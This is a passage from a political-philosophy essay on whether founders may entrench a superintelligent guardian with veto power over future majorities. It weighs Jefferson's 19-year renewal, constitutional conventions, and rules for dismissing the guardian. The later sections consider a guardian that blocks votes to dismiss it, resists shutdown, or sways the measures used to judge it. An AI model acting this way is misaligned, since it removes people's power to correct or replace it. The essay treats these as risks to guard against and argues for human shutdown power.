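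This may be too pessimistic about some vetoes, because a reason can be much easier to check than to find. It might take a superintelligence to notice that four scattered clauses in a 900-page statute would together leave the minority in case A without police protection, but any competent lawyer could confirm it once the clauses had been pointed out. Founders could allow the guardian to veto only when it publishes a reason that people can check. This rule would largely meet Rawls's standard, though it would exclude some correct vetoes that are impossible to explain. It would help less in case D, where the dispute is not mainly about facts.

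The override could meet Habermas's standard, which concerns its origin, only if the people living under it adopted, amended or renewed it themselves. Explaining it clearly does not help meet that standard.

Rost finds a more promising approach in the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. A patient can rely on a doctor with a good record without understanding pharmacology. But to judge the guardian's record, people would have to compare their history with what would have happened without the guardian, which nobody would know after 150 years. A system that understood people better than they understood it could also influence the measures they used to judge it.

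Adding more overseers might not help much. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders, so when one check is weak, the others can still work. But all these checks depend on overseers being able to judge the bank's work. Rost argues that if nobody can judge a superintelligence's work, the checks fail together. Rost accepts that better tools for interpreting AI systems might solve part of this problem, and that several systems with different objectives might check one another.

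### Re-enactment every 19 years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson calculated his 19-year term from a table of deaths. He began with an imaginary generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die 34 years later. At 21 they may bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real people are born and die every day, so he looked for a constant term, the time it takes for most adults alive on a given date to die.

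Jefferson wrote that enforcing a law for more than 19 years is "an act of force, and not of right". He based the limit on the French naturalist Buffon's record of the ages at which 23,994 people died. In a society where that many people are born every year and live to those ages, half of those over 21 at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. Under his rule, an override would come up for renewal every 19 years.

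Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law at any time does not leave people as free as they would be if the law expired. He said that they cannot all assemble, that some have more representation than others, and that factions and bribery get in the way, so a majority that wants to be rid of a law often fails. If the law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to organise instead.

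In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison countered that the same obstacles that keep a majority from repealing a bad law can also keep it from renewing a good one. He expected that if property law lapsed every 19 years, there would be violent struggles over what should replace it, and property would lose value as the date approached. He also feared that an expiring constitution might leave a country without a government for a time, and that regular revision would create factions and weaken people's respect for old institutions.

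The danger he saw for property owners would be greater for the 5% in case A. A majority that wanted to persecute them would only have to wait until year 152 and vote against renewal, or keep parliament deadlocked until the protection ran out. Families who expected this might leave years earlier.

Madison also pointed out that majority rule is itself inherited. He thought a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement, which people born later never expressly made. If every inherited rule needed fresh consent, each new generation would have to accept majority voting unanimously before it could vote on anything else. His solution was tacit assent, but people can't tacitly assent to a guardian that nobody can repeal or escape.

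Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, shows that re-enactment would not secure everyone's consent either. People who come of age between votes form a "lost generation". A woman who turns 18 in year 134, just after the renewal vote of year 133, must wait until she is 36 to vote on the next one. Voting every four years would shorten her wait but bring the cost and political turmoil more often. Otsuka expects little turmoil, since the parliaments of Britain and Israel can already change their constitutions by a simple majority and seldom make major reforms.

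Even people who vote may not have consented to the result. Agmon describes Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces conquered his city in 1948. He votes because he wants a representative who will serve his interests, so his ballot does not show that he accepts the state's authority.

These objections defeat re-enactment as a way of getting everyone's consent, but re-enactment could still have a democratic justification. Agmon replies that an existing democracy has no need to re-enact its laws. That assumes its citizens can change them, and under an override they cannot. A vote every 19 years would give the people of year 150 a power they would otherwise lack. The woman who has to wait until she is 36 has a complaint, but a much smaller one than if the vote never came. Tremmel (2019) points out in *Whose constitution?* that ordinary elections also make some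 young people wait four or five years.

### Conventions, commissions and delays

Expiry dates work badly for rules that protect later people. If a limit on pumping may lapse within 19 years, people who save water have little assurance that their successors will save it too. Expiry dates also burden people who are content with a rule, because they have to campaign to keep it. A debate that starts on a fixed date may also involve fewer citizens than one that starts because many of them want a change.

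Regular constitutional conventions avoid most of these problems if the old rules stay in force until the people agree on new ones and change requires a demanding procedure. A lottery could pick the convention's members, with some seats reserved for minorities. Experts could advise the members, and voters could decide on the convention's proposals in a referendum with a minimum turnout. Everyone would then have at least one real chance in their lifetime to change the rules, and no protection would expire automatically.

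Fourteen American states already ask voters at fixed intervals, usually every 10 or 20 years, whether to call a convention. By 1970, according to a count Tremmel cites, states had held 72 such votes, and voters had approved a convention in 29 of them. Only 21 conventions followed, because incumbent governments or legislatures resisted the other eight. If ordinary politicians could block more than a quarter of the conventions voters approved, a guardian that objected to one could easily stop it.

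Tremmel prefers a reform commission that would meet automatically about every 25 years, sit for no more than a year, and propose changes to individual clauses. He thinks spontaneous campaigns are not enough because people tend to stick with whatever rules they have. The United States has changed its constitution only 18 times, counting the Bill of Rights as one change, although members of Congress have proposed more than 11,000 amendments. Norway, whose procedure is less strict, has made about 200 changes since 1814. The comparison is rough, since one large amendment can matter more than many small ones, but it suggests that the procedure affects how much a constitution changes.

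The commission's proposals would have to go through the constitution's normal amendment procedure. If the override had no such procedure, six commissions could meet by year 150 without changing it.

Waldron thinks much less is necessary. Panic and temptation are short-lived, so a procedure that delays a decision can deal with them and still leave the decision to the majority.

### Four versions of the ban in case D

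The founders could make their ban on changing human motivation permanent or choose one of three weaker versions. Each option would treat the 60% majority of year 150 differently.

| Version of the ban | When the change could go ahead | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Never | The founders, in year 0, and the guardian whenever the meaning of the ban is in doubt |
| Amendable by two-thirds in two votes ten years apart | Ten years after support first reaches two-thirds, if it is still that high | A lasting two-thirds majority, and until one forms, the minority that wants to keep the ban |
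| Lapses after 19 years unless a majority renews it | Year 152 | The majority at each renewal date |
| Delays a decision by ten years | Year 160 | The majority of year 150, unless a majority reverses the decision before year 160 |

Even a unanimous vote could not change the permanent ban, although adult beneficiaries who all agree can end an English trust. Nor could anyone ever correct the guardian's mistakes, such as wrongly deciding that the ban covered treatment for depression. The other versions all let people overrule the guardian's decisions afterwards, as Kis requires, so its reading of the ban matters less.

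With the two-thirds rule, 34% of voters can keep the ban in force for as long as they like. Tremmel imagines a clause that takes a 75% vote to repeal and that 67% to 74% of citizens oppose for a hundred years. Tremmel points out that nobody could truthfully say the people had tacitly consented to it. The people who keep the ban in force are at least alive, so the others can try to persuade them. But the founders still gave that side an advantage in a reasonable disagreement. They would have some excuse for this if the banned change were irreversible or if children would inherit it, but hardly any if adults could try it and then reverse it. The ten-year gap between the two votes has the merit of letting people who were ten at the first take part in the second.

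The majority in case D happens to form only two years before a renewal date, whereas one that formed in year 134 would have waited 18. Letting this ban lapse is less dangerous than letting the protection in case A lapse, because nobody depends on the ban for safety. However, people who had changed their motives by the next regular renewal date, in year 171, would vote with the new ones, so the majority of year 152 might have more lasting influence than any before it. That is a reason to begin with reversible changes, but it does not show that the founders should have decided the matter.

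A delay takes the least away from the majority, but it is hard to justify as a cure for panic, since these people have already argued about the change for years. Anyone who wants the treatment but dies before year 160 would never get it. The founders would need to limit the guardian to one delay per proposal, or the guardian could treat every small revision as a new decision and restart the ten years.

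### The vote to dismiss the guardian

The three weaker versions work only if the guardian stands aside when it should. Rost argues that a formal power to overrule such a system is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. Somebody also has to count the votes and decide whether fraud or manipulation affected the result. If the guardian does this, it decides how far its own power extends. People who no longer trusted it to do so might vote to dismiss it.

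If the guardian may block that vote, nobody can correct anything it gets wrong, including a flaw in the founders' instruction or a gradual change in its goals. Even people who had never objected to its decisions would depend on its goodwill. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost draws on, calls this domination, and holds that people suffer it whenever someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

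If a simple majority may dismiss the guardian, the override protects nobody from that majority. The 60% in case A could dismiss the guardian one day and strip the minority of legal protection the next. The 60% in case B could abolish elections the same way.

If the founders forbade only dismissals meant to clear the way for persecution, the guardian would have to judge voters' motives, and it could suspect a bad motive behind any attempt to remove it. A procedural rule would leave it less discretion. Dismissal might require two votes ten years apart, with every adult entitled to vote and the guardian continuing its work in the meantime. The guardian could refuse to recognise a vote if the majority had excluded the 5%, because anyone could confirm the exclusion from the electoral roll. The minority would have ten years to find allies, strengthen the courts or leave. If 60% still wanted to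 persecute them in year 160, they would lose the guardian's protection.

A two-thirds requirement would save them from this majority, but it would also stop a 60% majority from removing a guardian that had begun to harm people. The founders have to set one threshold for both situations because they cannot know which will arise, and the guardian is the party least fit to judge which one has.

Whether anyone should be able to dismiss the guardian depends partly on what the override covers. If it includes the ban in case D, a guardian that nobody can dismiss imposes the founders' ideal on everyone forever without making anyone safer. If it covers only attacks like the one in case A, blocking a dismissal might save lives. After a dismissal, other people could still defend the minority, and a later generation could build another guardian, but neither would help those who had already died.

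No dismissal rule will work on a guardian that can resist and chooses to. Rost says that the power to shut such a system down must belong to identifiable human institutions that are able to use it. A system strong enough to resist would have to value accepting correction, or have a design that made resistance impossible however clever it was. Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence. The Roman Republic gave dictators full authority in an emergency for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, as soon as he had dealt with a military crisis. Other Romans expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. After 150 years of service, the guardian might face nobody able to punish it.

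People might also be unable to dismiss a guardian that would accept dismissal. If it had settled every serious dispute about rights for 150 years, their own courts might have lost the skill and the standing to protect anyone from a majority. The founders could reduce this danger by requiring human courts to hear each dispute first and letting the guardian act only if those courts failed or if waiting for them would cause deaths.
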